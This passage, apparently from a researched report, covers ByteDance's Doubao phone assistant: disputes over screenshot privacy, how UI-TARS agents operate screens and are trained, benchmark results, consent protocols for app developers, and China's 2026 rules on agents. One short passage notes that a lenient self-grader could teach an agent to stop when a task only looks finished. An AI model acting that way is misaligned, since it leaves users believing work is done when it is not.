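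The word "record" is more disputed. ByteDance had said on 13 December that the assistant took screenshots only after an instruction from the user, according to GMT8 Press' *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant* (2025), whose title is a machine translation of "Doubao Phone Assistant". It was responding to claims in videos that the assistant could copy images straight from the graphics memory and so capture even protected screens, such as keypads for entering bank passwords. ByteDance said it used the phone's normal screenshot function, which leaves out any screen that an app has marked as secure. The videos pointed to permissions that would allow capture from the graphics memory, but these do not show whether the assistant actually did this.

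The promise not to store or train on the images is harder to assess because users had no way to verify it independently when Ma spoke. ByteDance's own white paper supports the promise by describing encrypted connections, one-time keys that the system destroys after each request, and pseudonyms in place of account names. Its only statement on outside verification is that the company is building tools "over the long term" to prove that nobody can access users' sensitive data.

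The promise is also limited to screen images. Elsewhere, the white paper says that ByteDance retains "necessary interaction data" and keeps encrypted user files in the cloud. It says in one passage that the architecture ensures sensitive data is never used to train a model, but in another that such data is not used for training "by default", which leaves room for exceptions.

In a video that spread on Chinese social media and has since disappeared, a user found their bank balance on the Doubao phone and again on other devices where they had signed in to Doubao, according to Sacks. Other users tried the same thing and found card balances and unpaid bills. The assistant may have read the balance aloud or written it in a reply, and Doubao may then have copied the conversation to the user's other devices, as chat apps do. In that case, the balance would have appeared on those devices even if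 ByteDance had deleted every screenshot. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both the video and ByteDance's promise.

None of this shows that ByteDance kept the images or trained on them. Ma's objection does not depend on that, though. When the assistant replies to a WeChat message, it uploads an image containing the words of the other person, who has not authorised anything. ByteDance's answer relied on the user's consent and did not address this. Ma also had a stake in the matter. In the same speech he praised Alibaba for connecting Qwen to its own services, and explained that WeChat would add AI slowly and in its own way. An outside assistant that could freely operate WeChat would have disrupted that plan even without uploading any images.

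### Early 2026: negotiations, a second phone and the case for an app

ByteDance started work on a full version of the phone at the end of 2025, according to a late January 2026 report by 智能涌现, a publication of the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, which 經濟通 relayed. Supply-chain sources expected a second handset, again with Nubia, in the middle or late second quarter. ByteDance had not replied to questions about it. The phone went on sale in September, several months later than those sources had expected.

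The report also said that the phone team was negotiating with most of the leading app companies and had settled some common permissions with firms in ride-hailing, food delivery and ticketing. The team would keep the screen-operating approach too. According to an unnamed phone-industry analyst, ByteDance had nothing to offer app companies in December, so its strategy was to build a product that did not need their agreement, to give them a reason to talk. This explanation may be too generous, since the product also provoked blocks that almost paralysed it, according to World Journal's summary of the same report, *AI權限爭議後 豆包新款手機下季亮相* (2026). Still, if the report is right, some app companies had agreed to terms within two months of the launch.

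World Journal's summary also cites Ren Ju, who founded a company that makes agents for phones and other devices. He thought the apps had blocked the first product so quickly because it had few users and ran on only one phone model, and that software spread across many phones would be harder to restrict. ByteDance was reportedly also trying to reach more phones by selling individual components to large makers such as OPPO and vivo and offering smaller ones a built-in Doubao assistant for a fee.

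Ren was talking about software that phone makers install. No source explains why the same team would also try a standalone app, so the reasons given here are inference. One is that relying on phone makers limited the assistant's reach. The large ones had their own assistants, and as Xiao noted, none was eager to give an outside company system-level control. An app doesn't need a phone maker's cooperation and can reach people on the phones they already own, including iPhones. Doubao also had an enormous audience to offer it to.

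Another reason is that much of a personal agent works without operating other companies' apps. It needs no permission from Taobao to remember when the user opened a bag of cat food or to send a reminder. If the reported agreements with ride-hailing and delivery companies held, an app might also call those services directly and avoid another dispute like the one in December. The team could develop the memory and the unprompted messages while the arguments about the phone continued.

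However, an ordinary app would lose the INJECT_EVENTS permission, so it could not open Taobao, search for headphones and tap through to the order as the M153 had done. ByteDance would have to find another way to do the same task.

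## How an agent operates other apps: ByteDance's UI-TARS and the limits of an ordinary app

ByteDance has not published Spell's design, and outsiders do not know which model the April version used or whether it could operate other apps. But the company has published a method for operating apps through their screens. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version in January 2025, and the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) followed in September, less than three months before the Doubao phone went on sale.

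UI-TARS is a screen-operating agent, also called a graphical user interface (GUI) agent. It works only from an image of the screen and responds with taps, swipes and typing. Many earlier agents relied on the code or text description behind a page, which often required special permission to read.

The evidence that the phone assistant used UI-TARS is circumstantial. ByteDance's cloud business has offered other companies a model whose name combines Doubao and UI-TARS since April 2025, according to its product page, Volcano Engine's *doubao-1.5-ui-tars* (2025). The phone assistant also worked in the same way as UI-TARS. Each round of UI-TARS-2 took 4.0 seconds on average, or 2.5 in a compressed version, close to the reported interval between the phone's screenshots. But other companies' screen-operating agents work in much the same way, and ByteDance has not named the model in the phone.

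ByteDance's general-purpose Seed models have since gained the same ability. The company presented Doubao 2.0 in February 2026 as a model for carrying out complex tasks, according to The Straits Times' *China’s ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 AI model for ‘agent era’*. Its successor, Seed2.1, came out in June. In November, versions of Seed2.1 were still the only in-house models in Doubao Work, as IT之家's *豆包工作接入 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash、Kimi K3.1 Pro 等第三方模型，同步上线额度消耗倍率与限时优惠* shows. So if Xiaodou operates any screens, it probably uses a Seed model to do it. The UI-TARS papers explain the method but don't describe the product.

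### From screenshot to tap

In the headphones errand, suppose Taobao is showing search results. Software on the device takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's request and a record of the task so far. The model replies with some reasoning, which Qin and colleagues call a "thought", and one action. The thought might be that the results are sorted by popularity, so the next step is to sort them by price.

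The action comes from a short, fixed list. On any device, the model can click, drag, scroll, type or wait. On phones it can also press and hold, or use the back, home and enter buttons. UI-TARS gives the coordinates of a click as fractions of the screen's width and height. If the model places the sort button at (0.90, 0.06) on a screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, the software taps 972 pixels from the left and 144 from the top. The same fractions work on a phone with a different resolution if the layout is the same.

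The software then takes a new screenshot and the cycle starts again. The model has to infer from the new image whether the tap worked, because no separate program confirms it. If the list is now in price order, the model can open the cheapest listing, but if an advertisement covers the page, it has to close the ad first. The loop ends when the model chooses an action called "Finished". Another action, "CallUser", hands control to the user, for example to log in.

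The model's memory during a task is limited. The first UI-TARS received all its earlier thoughts and actions as text, but only the last five screenshots, because images quickly fill the context window. By the time the agent has searched JD.com, the screenshot showing Taobao's price is gone, and the price remains available only if the model recorded it as text. The agent could therefore buy the wrong pair even if every tap was accurate.

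### How ByteDance trained the models

Qin and colleagues started with Qwen-2-VL, an Alibaba model that could already interpret images, and trained it further on about 50 billion tokens, the small units into which models divide their data. Part of this training taught the model to read screens, which is harder than reading photographs because an important icon may be only 10 pixels wide. The tasks included describing single buttons and whole pages, and identifying what had changed between two screenshots, which the model must do after every tap.

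UI-TARS learned whole tasks by imitating people. ByteDance recorded annotators working on PCs and added public collections of recordings, including about 145,000 phone recordings that averaged 9.6 steps each. A recording shows what a person clicked but not why, so the researchers had another model write a reason for each click. A model that has been shown the click can invent a plausible reason for it, so they also had an early version of UI-TARS propose reasons and actions without seeing the click, and kept only the reasons that led to the click the person had made.

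To collect the reasons for UI-TARS-2, ByteDance installed a recording tool on annotators' own computers and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, and novices worked through unfamiliar ones by trial and error. ByteDance had first tried adding the reasons afterwards, but found it nearly impossible to reconstruct what the annotators had been thinking.

A model trained on clean demonstrations also never learns what to do after a mistake. Qin and colleagues ran UI-TARS on hundreds of virtual computers and had annotators find the step where an attempt went wrong. The annotators supplied the right action for that step and the best action to take after the mistake. In one example, the agent means to bookmark a web page but closes it, so the next step is to reopen the page and try again. A further round of training used the pairs of wrong and corrected actions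 to make the corrected ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

UI-TARS-2 relied more on reinforcement learning. The model attempts an entire task without being shown the right clicks and receives a reward that depends mostly on the outcome. Training then makes the choices that led to success more likely. Because a single reward after dozens of clicks does not show which ones helped, ByteDance trained a second model to estimate, at any point in an attempt, how well it would turn out. A click that raises this estimate gets credit even if the reward comes much later.

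Someone or something also has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. In games, a script could read the score. General tasks on 690 websites had no answer key, so UI-TARS-2 itself graded the attempts, using the text record and the last five screenshots. ByteDance checked these grades against human judgments of 300 attempts. The grades scored 83.8 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect, and the grader fairly often passed attempts that had failed.

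The training still raised the model's score on a test of Android tasks from 64.6% to 73.3%, although most of its general practice had been in web browsers. ByteDance's explanation is that failed attempts also contain many correct steps, which deserve a reward. That is reasonable, but training with a lenient grader could also teach an agent to stop when a task merely looks finished. If the agent were shopping, the user could be left expecting an order that never went through.

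### What the test scores measure

The Android test is *AndroidWorld* (2024), which has 116 tasks in 20 real apps on a simulated phone. Its software varies details such as names and dates between runs and automatically checks whether the agent completed the task. *OSWorld* (2024) is a similar test for computers, with 369 tasks such as editing files or moving information between programs. The original UI-TARS completed 46.6% of the AndroidWorld tasks and 24.6% of the OSWorld tasks. Eight months later, UI-TARS-2 reached 73.3% and 47.5%. In ByteDance's comparison, it beat the OpenAI and Anthropic agents on both tests wherever scores were available.

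Both results are now out of date. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, has since fixed more than 300 problems in it and released the corrected version as OSWorld-Verified, so old scores are not directly comparable with new ones. For phones, developers also use MobileWorld, which has longer tasks that often involve several apps. ByteDance Seed reported the highest MobileWorld score in June 2026 in *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026), but Alibaba overtook it a month later with a specialised agent, described in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026).

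The table combines Alibaba's results with an earlier comparison by ByteDance Seed. Some figures for rival models are calculated from the leads Alibaba reported over them.

| Model | MobileWorld | MobileWorld-Real (physical phones) | OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.8 | 52.1% | – | 61.9% |
| Seed2.0 Lite, April 2026 version | 64.6% | – | 64.4% |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 73.2% | 88.7% | Below 79.5% |
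| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.3% | 86.2% | 64.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.4% | – | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.5% | 84.7% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.1% | 85.4% | – |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 82.1% | 92.2% | 79.5% |

So ByteDance is close to the leaders on phones and further behind on computers. The American companies have released stronger models since July, so their current products probably do better than these figures.

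AndroidWorld scores have also risen, but they depend heavily on who runs the test. FinalRun's developers reported 97.4% for their agent. *AndroidFlux* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, measured 71.6% for the same agent, and *Coati* (2026) measured 59.9%. The tests may have used different underlying models and permissions, but the gaps are larger than most differences between rival products. *Coati*'s own agent averaged 86.5% over three runs, which makes this one of the better-supported high results.

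A simulated phone is also easier for an agent to use than a real one. *AndroidReality* (2026) notes that developers mostly build and test these agents in clean conditions, where nothing on the screen changes unexpectedly and every tap registers. *HyMobileAgent* (2026), for example, reports that its agent completed 82.6% of the AndroidWorld tasks but only 42.0% of a separate set on physical phones with Chinese apps, under strict grading.

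Alibaba's agent scored 92.2% on physical phones, but the test was probably easier than *HyMobileAgent*'s. Alibaba wrote the test and trained its agent on more than 100 real handsets, yet general models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also scored around 85% without that training. Neither test gives a good estimate of how often an assistant would complete a particular user's errands.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

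Even a very accurate agent can fail often if a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 98% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 67% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds about 36% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
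| 98% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 78% |

The headphones errand could easily take 20 steps. To get it right nine times out of ten, the agent would need about 99.5% accuracy per step.

The formula is crude because steps are not equally difficult or independent of one another. Most taps are easy, and a few, such as setting a date on an unfamiliar calendar, cause most failures. An agent that fails at the calendar once will probably fail at it again. In *Coati*'s results, failures also cluster by task. If its agent had an 86.5% chance of solving every task in every run, it would have solved about 75 of the 116 tasks in all three runs, but it solved 95. The agent was dependable on most tasks and repeatedly failed on a few, which is better for users than random failure because they can learn which tasks not to give it.

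The formula also counts every error as fatal, although an agent can often go back and try again. Suppose an agent makes an error on 5% of steps but notices and repairs 80% of those errors. Only 1% of steps then end in an unrepaired error, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. The repairs take extra steps, which lower that chance to about 80%. An agent with 95% accuracy that repairs 60% of its errors does about as well as one with 98% accuracy that repairs none. This is why ByteDance put so much work into teaching UI-TARS to recover from errors.

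Recovering from an error is still difficult. *AndroidFlux* compared agents starting 80 tasks from scratch with the same agents taking over just after a first error. MobileRun, which used a Gemini model, completed 63 tasks from a clean start and 54 after an error. FinalRun dropped from 53 to 33. Some errors also leave no sign on the screen. If the agent picks last year's version of the headphones, every later page can look normal. Other errors are visible but too late to fix, such as a message sent to the wrong person.

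The systems tested so far fail to complete most very long tasks. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes a newer test of 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person about 1.6 hours each, with up to 500 agent steps allowed. Alibaba's agent completed 13.9% of them in full, the second-best result in its comparison, but on average earned 40.0% of the available credit for partial progress. Partial progress on a report may save its author some time, but a personal agent that only partly completes a trip booking may leave the user with a flight and no hotel.

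### What an app from an app store can do

All of this depends on taking screenshots of other apps and tapping inside them, which ZTE's system-level permission allowed on the Nubia M153. According to SMU in Singapore, its computer scientist Pradeep Reddy Varakantham was surprised that ZTE had granted the permission without the app developers' consent. Xiaodou is a downloaded app, so it has to work without that permission.

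On an iPhone, an ordinary app cannot tap, swipe or type inside another, and no setting changes that. It can open another app through a link, sometimes on a particular page, but the user then has to do the rest, as they would in Taobao for the headphones errand.

An ordinary Android app can operate other apps only through an accessibility service, which can read their screens and press their buttons. These services exist mainly for people who cannot easily see or touch the screen. The owner has to switch the service on in the phone's settings, and app stores and phone makers can restrict which apps may offer one. *Coati*'s agent uses only this kind of access. A rival agent in the same study, Artemis, scored 77.6% with accessibility access alone and 76.5% when it could also use Android's developer tools. So an installable app can operate an Android phone quite well if it has permission. But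 other apps can detect an accessibility service and refuse to run, and after the blocks of December 2025, ByteDance had good reason to expect this.

A standalone assistant therefore needs other routes, and the most orderly is the connector. The user logs in to the other service and approves the link, and the service gives the agent a digital key to certain functions. To find headphones, the agent would send the shop a request with their model name and receive a list of sellers and prices. It would not have to find the search box, close advertisements or read numbers from a picture. If each step had a 98% chance of success, an errand that took three requests (two searches and an order) would succeed 94% of the time, compared with 67% for one that took 20 taps. It would also be faster, since 20 taps take 50 to 80 seconds at the speed of UI-TARS-2.

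ByteDance's own results support bypassing the screen where possible. When UI-TARS-2 could use software tools as well as a browser window, its score on a set of difficult research questions in English rose from 7.0% to 29.6%, and on a Chinese set from 32.1% to 50.5%. Like connectors to shops, those tools replaced clicks with direct commands. ByteDance Seed says that training Seed2.1 to choose between screen actions and other kinds of action cut the average number of steps per task by 16%.

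But direct commands do not cover everything. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents that controlled Android through typed commands instead of the screen. The best completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld tasks, more than any screen-operating agent in the same study. But even an ideal set of commands could complete only 88.8%, because some functions were available only on the screen. A connector is usually more limited still, since the other company decides what to include. A shop might let agents search but not apply coupons, or might charge for access. Varakantham thought that agents and apps could coexist if apps offered paid interfaces and agents shared their revenue.

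ByteDance does not need to negotiate for access to its own services. Xiaodou can look up what a user has bought on Douyin, and it has connectors to outside services such as the map app Amap, as World Journal reported. An assistant with much better access to its maker's shop than to other shops may steer people there, even if nobody at ByteDance intends it to.

An agent's maker can also run a browser, or a complete virtual phone, on its own servers. The agent can then see and tap everything, because its maker controls the operating system. ByteDance has the infrastructure for this, since it trained UI-TARS-2 on several thousand virtual machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Android. An iPhone owner could send a task to such a machine and put the phone away. But the user would have to log in to Taobao on a ByteDance computer, and Taobao might well treat a login from a data centre as suspicious.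 The agent would also still make mistakes in operating the screen.

The agent can also use the user's own computer, because Windows and macOS allow one program to control others with the owner's permission. Doubao Work already does this. IT之家 reported that an October update lets users record a task on their computer, explain it aloud and save it as a skill for the agent to repeat. They can also send a job from their phone to a locked Mac. This avoids the iPhone's restrictions without a cloud machine, but only for people who have a suitable computer and leave it on.

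| Route | Coverage | Reliability | Speed | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen operation with system-level permission | Nearly every app on that phone | Errors add up over long tasks | Several seconds per step | User and phone maker; apps can still block it |
| Screen operation through an Android accessibility service | Most Android apps, but nothing on iPhones | Much the same | Much the same | User, within the rules of Android and the app store; apps can still block it |
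| Connector | Only the functions that the other company offers | High, because a task needs few steps | Often one request instead of many taps | User and the other company |
| The agent maker's own services | Only the maker's products | High | As fast as a connector | User |
| Browser or virtual phone in the cloud | Most websites, and apps that accept a virtual phone | Errors add up, and logins may fail | Slow, but the user's phone stays free | User; the other company can refuse the login |
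| The user's own computer | Websites and desktop programs | Errors add up over long tasks | Slow, and the computer must be on | User; websites can still block it |

A good agent would combine these methods. In Alibaba's demonstration of Qwen-UI-Agent, after a notification that a flight has been cancelled, the agent looks up alternatives through a direct link to a search service, asks the user to approve one, and books it by tapping through an app.

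For the headphones, however, no combination of these routes gives ByteDance reliable access to Taobao if Alibaba objects. A connector needs Alibaba's agreement, and Alibaba can try to block the other routes. Without access, the assistant can still report the lowest price it found, but the user can't tell whether the headphones were cheaper on Taobao.

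## Who must consent: ByteDance's screen automation protocol and China's rules of autumn 2026

On 14 September 2026, ByteDance released the consumer version of the Doubao phone assistant, together with rules that let app developers keep the assistant out of their apps. Developers had 30 days to refuse, after which ByteDance would treat silence as permission. On 6 November, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which licenses phones in China, published a notice with the opposite default, under which an agent needs a declaration of consent signed electronically by the app's developer.

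### The consumer phone and SAEP

The first phone with the consumer version was ZTE's Nubia NaviX Ultra. 經濟通 reported that it has a dedicated AI button with a fingerprint reader, so the owner can give the assistant a task without unlocking the phone separately. The assistant can also use whatever is on the screen as context. A user can point the camera at a living room and ask for a product that matches the decor, fits the space and stays within a budget, and the assistant searches a shopping platform for it.

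Operating other apps, which had led to the blocks of December 2025, was a smaller part of this launch. ByteDance offered it only as a beta feature, according to Global Times. Ma Jihua, a telecoms industry observer, told the paper that the assistant improved on existing phones but not enough to reshape the industry, and that its future depended on deeper integration with apps.

ByteDance planned to get that integration through the Screen Automation Execution Protocol, or SAEP. The fullest account is by 张颖, a writer for the legal publication Internet Law Review, in *阿宝、小微和豆包* (2026). ByteDance wrote SAEP and it governs only ByteDance's assistant, though 张 calls it an industry standard. Developers can declare restrictions for a whole app, for particular pages, or for particular purposes, such as posting something. 张 counts seven options, and the table gives examples of what each could mean in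 a shopping app.

| Option | Possible effect in a shopping app |
|---|---|
| Full ban | The assistant cannot operate the app at all |
| Ban on particular pages | It can browse products but not the order history |
| No screenshots or simulated input | It cannot see or fill in the page for card details |
| No changes to content | It cannot edit a saved delivery address |
| Limits on posting | It cannot publish a review |
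| Limits on deletion | It cannot remove old orders |
| Limits on claiming benefits | It cannot collect coupons |

Such detailed choices allow for compromise. In the headphones errand, Taobao could let the assistant search and compare but not claim coupons. The accounts of SAEP list these choices but don't explain what a declaration looks like, for example a line in the app's code or a form on ByteDance's website.

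What happens to an app depends on the developer's answer and the date:

| Type of app | 14 September to 14 October | After 14 October |
|---|---|---|
| The phone's own system apps and ByteDance's apps | Open to the assistant | Open |
| Developer has agreed | Open | Open |
| Developer has refused | Closed | Closed |
| Developer has not answered | Closed | Opens in stages, according to risk |

The assistant could therefore complete errands in very few outside apps during the notice period. 张 lists the ride-hailing service Caocao, a map service, and two ByteDance products, the music app Qishui and Feishu.

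On 14 October, ByteDance announced that the period had ended and published the list of 155 apps whose developers had refused. Tencent accounted for 66 of them and Alibaba for 23. The video company Kuaishou had 14 and the delivery company Meituan 11, according to *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力* (2026), an article in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报 (Lianhe Zaobao). These four groups made up nearly three quarters of the list. Most of them compete with ByteDance in video, shopping or AI, as do some others that refused, such as Pinduoduo, DeepSeek and Kimi. The list also included banks and the three national phone networks. 萬 attributes their refusals to worries about account security, privacy and liability.

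A week later, ByteDance barred the assistant from the whole financial sector, including banks, trust companies, payment services and lenders, and no longer took silence from the developers of these apps as permission. It had announced a similar restriction for banking and payment apps in December 2025. People in the industry told 联合早报 that an assistant that reads the screen may see verification codes and private notifications, and that a mistaken transfer or share trade may be impossible to reverse. 최 adds in *'14억의 AI비서' 中 더우바오 금융 앱 제한, 계좌 사고 우려에 제동* that it is unclear whether the bank, the user, the AI company or the phone maker would bear the loss.

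### Does silence count as consent?

ByteDance has not published a step-by-step defence of SAEP's default, but the default rests on an argument something like this:

1. The owner of a phone may let an assistant do what the owner could do by hand.
2. An app's developer may still refuse, and the assistant must respect the refusal.
3. ByteDance gave developers adequate notice of this rule.
4. Refusing costs a developer little or nothing.
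5. A developer who knows the rule and can easily refuse, but does not, has agreed.

The app companies have disputed the owner's right to delegate since December. An owner uses an app on the terms its company sets, and those terms may forbid automation. Still, the right to delegate has serious support, including from the law professor Liu Xiaochun. If the owner's permission were enough, ByteDance would not need the developers' consent, and SAEP would be a courtesy to them. But ByteDance promised never to operate an app whose developer refuses. It could make that promise without conceding that developers have a legal right to refuse, but it can hardly argue now that their wishes are irrelevant.

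Whether the notice was adequate probably depended on the developer's size. Tencent and Alibaba could not have missed an announcement aimed largely at them, but a two-person company with a recipe app easily could have, and nothing in the reports indicates that ByteDance contacted developers individually. 张 contrasts SAEP with WeChat, whose assistant stays out of an app if the developer ignores WeChat's invitation. A developer who ignores SAEP may find an assistant operating its app without ever having learned that it had a choice.

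ByteDance has a better case on the burden to developers. 최 reports that developers can still refuse at any time after the notice period and that ByteDance promised to act on such requests quickly, so a mistake is easy to correct. But the burden would grow if other companies copied the scheme, because a developer might then have to follow the announcements of a dozen assistant makers and refuse each one separately.

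The list's later growth casts doubt on the last step. By 21 October it had reached 166 apps, and the additions 联合早报 names are the classified-ads site 58.com, the fitness app Keep and the hotel group Huazhu's app. Their developers were not on the list when the deadline passed, but refused within a week. They may have only just noticed the rule or needed longer to decide, but in either case their silence on 14 October did not mean they agreed.

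张's legal objection also concerns this step. Under Article 140(2) of China's Civil Code, silence expresses a person's intention only if a law provides for it, the parties have agreed on it, or it fits their established practice with each other. SAEP fits none of these well. 张 cites no law that turns an unanswered notice of this kind into consent. Developers who never replied did not agree to let silence bind them. As for established practice, ByteDance's assistant had been in use for less than a year, and outside apps had mainly dealt with it by blocking it.

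ByteDance could answer that it doesn't claim a contract with developers who stay silent, but relies on the user's permission and honours any developer's objection. Search engines have worked this way for decades. A website can list the pages it doesn't want crawled in a file called robots.txt, and crawlers generally treat the absence of such a file as permission. On this view Article 140 is irrelevant, and whether operating an app is lawful would depend on other rules, such as those on unfair competition and personal data.

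The comparison with search engines is helpful, but it also shows why app companies resist. A search engine usually sends visitors to a site, so most site owners are glad to be included, whereas an assistant that shops for people takes visitors away. 张 similarly asks whether automation benefits or harms the company whose app the assistant operates. ByteDance's guess that silence means agreement would often be right for a small ride-hailing firm that wants more orders, but it is a poor guess for any company that earns its money from users' attention.

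SAEP improved on the first phone, which gave developers no say, but it is a weak way to establish their consent.

### Alipay and WeChat chose other defaults

Alipay and WeChat faced the same question in June 2026, when they introduced agents inside their apps. Both host mini-programs, which are small apps made by outside businesses. An agent there has a narrower range than one built into a phone, but it still acts inside software that another business wrote.

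Alipay's agent, Abao, can use every mini-program by default. If a merchant has packaged its service for agents, Abao calls the functions directly. If the merchant has done nothing, Abao reads the mini-program's screen and simulates taps, much like the Doubao phone. 张 writes that merchants can avoid this only by making a declaration in Alipay's management system or adapting their interface. Switching to the AI version of Alipay also gives Abao permission to access the user's bills, orders and utility payments, and users who want to limit this have to turn off the permissions one by one in the settings. Payments and medical insurance need separate confirmation.

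Alipay is on ByteDance's list of refusals, while its own agent, Abao, operates merchants' mini-programs without asking the merchants first. However, merchants on Alipay already have a contract with the company, and its terms could provide for the agent's access. That would bring Abao closer to the Civil Code's exception for agreements between the parties. ByteDance has no such relationship with most developers.

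WeChat's agent, Xiaowei, needs the developer's consent first. On 8 June, WeChat let mini-program developers join either by allowing it to derive functions from their existing pages automatically or by building the functions themselves. A developer who does neither stays out. The user must then authorise Xiaowei as well, since it cannot carry data from one service to another by default. For purchases, WeChat added a separate "AI card" on 17 June, with limits that the user sets, but the user still has to enter the password or pass the biometric check. Even when everyone has agreed, Xiaowei will draft a social media post but won't publish it, and it won't send mass messages.

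| | Abao (Alipay) | Xiaowei (WeChat) | Doubao phone assistant under SAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the developer does nothing | The agent operates the mini-program | The agent stays out | The agent stayed out for 30 days, then could begin to enter |
| User's starting position | Broad access, which the user can reduce | No access across services until the user allows it | The user turns on phone operation |
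| Sensitive actions | Separate confirmation for payments and medical insurance | The user completes payments; the agent does not post or send mass messages | Financial apps closed since October |

WeChat's approach is the most cautious of the three, but large companies including Meituan, JD.com and the travel company Ctrip joined early. Meituan's 11 refusals of the Doubao assistant are not a rejection of agents in general, since it was willing to work with one when it could decide in advance which functions to offer. WeChat is applying the same principle to phone makers' assistants. 聯合新聞網's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕* reports that Honor and other makers have joined a scheme in which the phone's agent sends a request to WeChat's agent and gets access to a limited set of functions.

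WeChat has an enormous number of mini-programs, and businesses want to reach its users, so it can wait for them to opt in. ByteDance's assistant was on only two phone models. If ByteDance had waited for every developer to reply, the assistant might have had almost no apps to operate.

### The ministry's notice

The Korean news site OhmyNews described an "October notice" that bars agents from operating an app unless its developer has consented with an electronic signature. This is almost certainly MIIT's Notice on Strengthening the Network Access Management of Agent Terminal Devices, which contains the same rule. The ministry published it on 6 November, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), so OhmyNews may be using the date officials signed it.

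The notice deals mainly with devices that come with an agent preinstalled, such as phones, tablets and wearables. IT之家 reproduced its four tasks at length. The last, on app stores, contains the consent rule. Stores should get app developers to declare, by electronic signature, whether they agree to let agents call their apps. Agents "may not forcibly call" an app whose developer has not declared consent.

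The other tasks create several checks on phones like the NaviX Ultra:

- Before a new model gets its network access licence, testers must check that the agent works properly on it. The maker must also have the phone assessed for fraud risks.
- Each agent should carry a unique identity code.
- A maker that upgrades an agent on phones already in use must send MIIT a plan covering the users, functions and security measures involved. It can formally offer the upgraded service only after an expert review.
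- App stores must check the agents they list and remove those whose developers fail to complete the compatibility tests.

OhmyNews sees fraud prevention, ahead of AI ethics, as the main concern behind China's rules on agents. That emphasis is understandable, because a criminal with remote control of a victim's phone can do much the same things as an assistant that operates the screen.

A ministry's notice ranks below a law or a State Council regulation in China. It can still be very effective, because a phone maker can't sell a model without the licence and an agent's developer needs the app stores. But the four tasks IT之家 lists include no fine for an agent that calls an app without consent, and neither Xinhua nor IT之家 says when developers' declarations must be in place. 天极网's *工信部为智能体终端立规* (2026) reports that a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications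 Technology, will work with testing bodies to build a registry of agent versions and compatible devices. That registry would record whether an agent works on a phone, not whether WeChat has agreed to let the agent operate its app.

### Did the notice override SAEP?

SAEP permitted screen automation unless a developer had refused it. On the most natural reading, the ministry's notice forbids it unless the developer has declared consent, so it is no longer permitted when a developer has said nothing. ByteDance's more permissive rule would then have been in effect for 23 days before the ministry published its own.

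Two words leave ByteDance some room to argue. One is "call" (*diaoyong*), which programmers use for a direct request to another program's functions. ByteDance could argue that tapping on a screen is not a call. That would be strange, because the notice would then cover direct requests, the more orderly way of using another app, but not screen tapping, which caused the dispute. OhmyNews applies the rule to simulated taps without hesitation, and the ministry's references to permissions and to carrying out tasks also suggest a broad meaning.

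The word "forcibly" (*qiangzhi*) is harder to interpret. It might mean that any call without declared consent is forced, or only that an agent must not override an app that resists. Under the second reading, developers who neither agree nor object would remain in a grey area, much as under SAEP. The first reading fits the sentence better, since it makes declared consent the condition and does not mention refusal. 李雁争 of Shanghai Securities News also takes it that way in *智能体终端准入新规落地 端侧AI迈入全链条合规时代* (2026), explaining that developers must expressly authorise calls and that agents may not force access without authorisation.

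The rule on upgrades also affects SAEP. ByteDance had planned to open silent apps to its assistant in stages. If a stage requires new software on the phone, ZTE, as the maker, must submit a plan to the ministry and wait for the review. 李 writes that some companies used to release new functions first and report them afterwards, and that the notice is meant to end this. ByteDance might instead open more apps by changing a list on its own servers, and it is unclear whether the ministry would count that as an upgrade.

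There are no reports that ByteDance has withdrawn SAEP or changed its default in response. SAEP conflicts with the notice only in how it treats a developer's silence. Its page-by-page restrictions remain useful, because a developer who signs a declaration of consent may still want to keep the assistant away from certain pages.

The notice gives ByteDance the clearer rules it had asked for in December 2025, but it leaves companies free to ban AI operation outright.

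### Consent from the user

The notice deals with developers. A separate initiative in September 2026, which OhmyNews attributes to China's cybersecurity association, concerned users. OhmyNews reports that the association asked companies to inform users again at important moments, such as when an agent first runs, when its permissions change and before a sensitive operation. It also opposed pre-ticked boxes and blanket authorisation, where one agreement covers many kinds of access.

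The initiative is an association's appeal to companies and carries no penalties, although OhmyNews writes that it "prohibited" these practices. Some of it overlaps with the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which is binding and requires separate consent for the use of sensitive data, including financial accounts and medical information. A regulator could therefore use that law against the worst cases of bundled consent.

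Abao's single switch for bills, orders and utility payments looks much like the blanket authorisation that the association opposes. Xiaowei comes closer to the association's recommendations. "Always allow" buttons are harder to judge, because a user who presses one has at least made an active choice.

In a voluntary convention of 4 November, two days before MIIT published its notice, 20 initiators also promised users final control over important matters. They promised to open interfaces and to define who authorises a task and who is responsible for it. The initiators include Tencent, Alibaba and Alipay's parent company Ant Group, as well as Douyin for the ByteDance side, according to 联合早报's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). Companies on both sides of the Doubao dispute therefore signed up, but the principles are general enough for each to believe that it already follows them.

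None of these documents, as reported, deals with the other people in a chat, whose messages the assistant uploads without their consent. SAEP at least lets a messaging app forbid screenshots of its chats. Xiang Ligang, who heads an industry alliance, told 李 that agents should process data on the device where possible and delete anything sent to the cloud immediately after use. He also wants independent security audits to be required for network access. An audit could check whether ByteDance keeps its promise of "no storage, no training".

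### Earlier policy and standards

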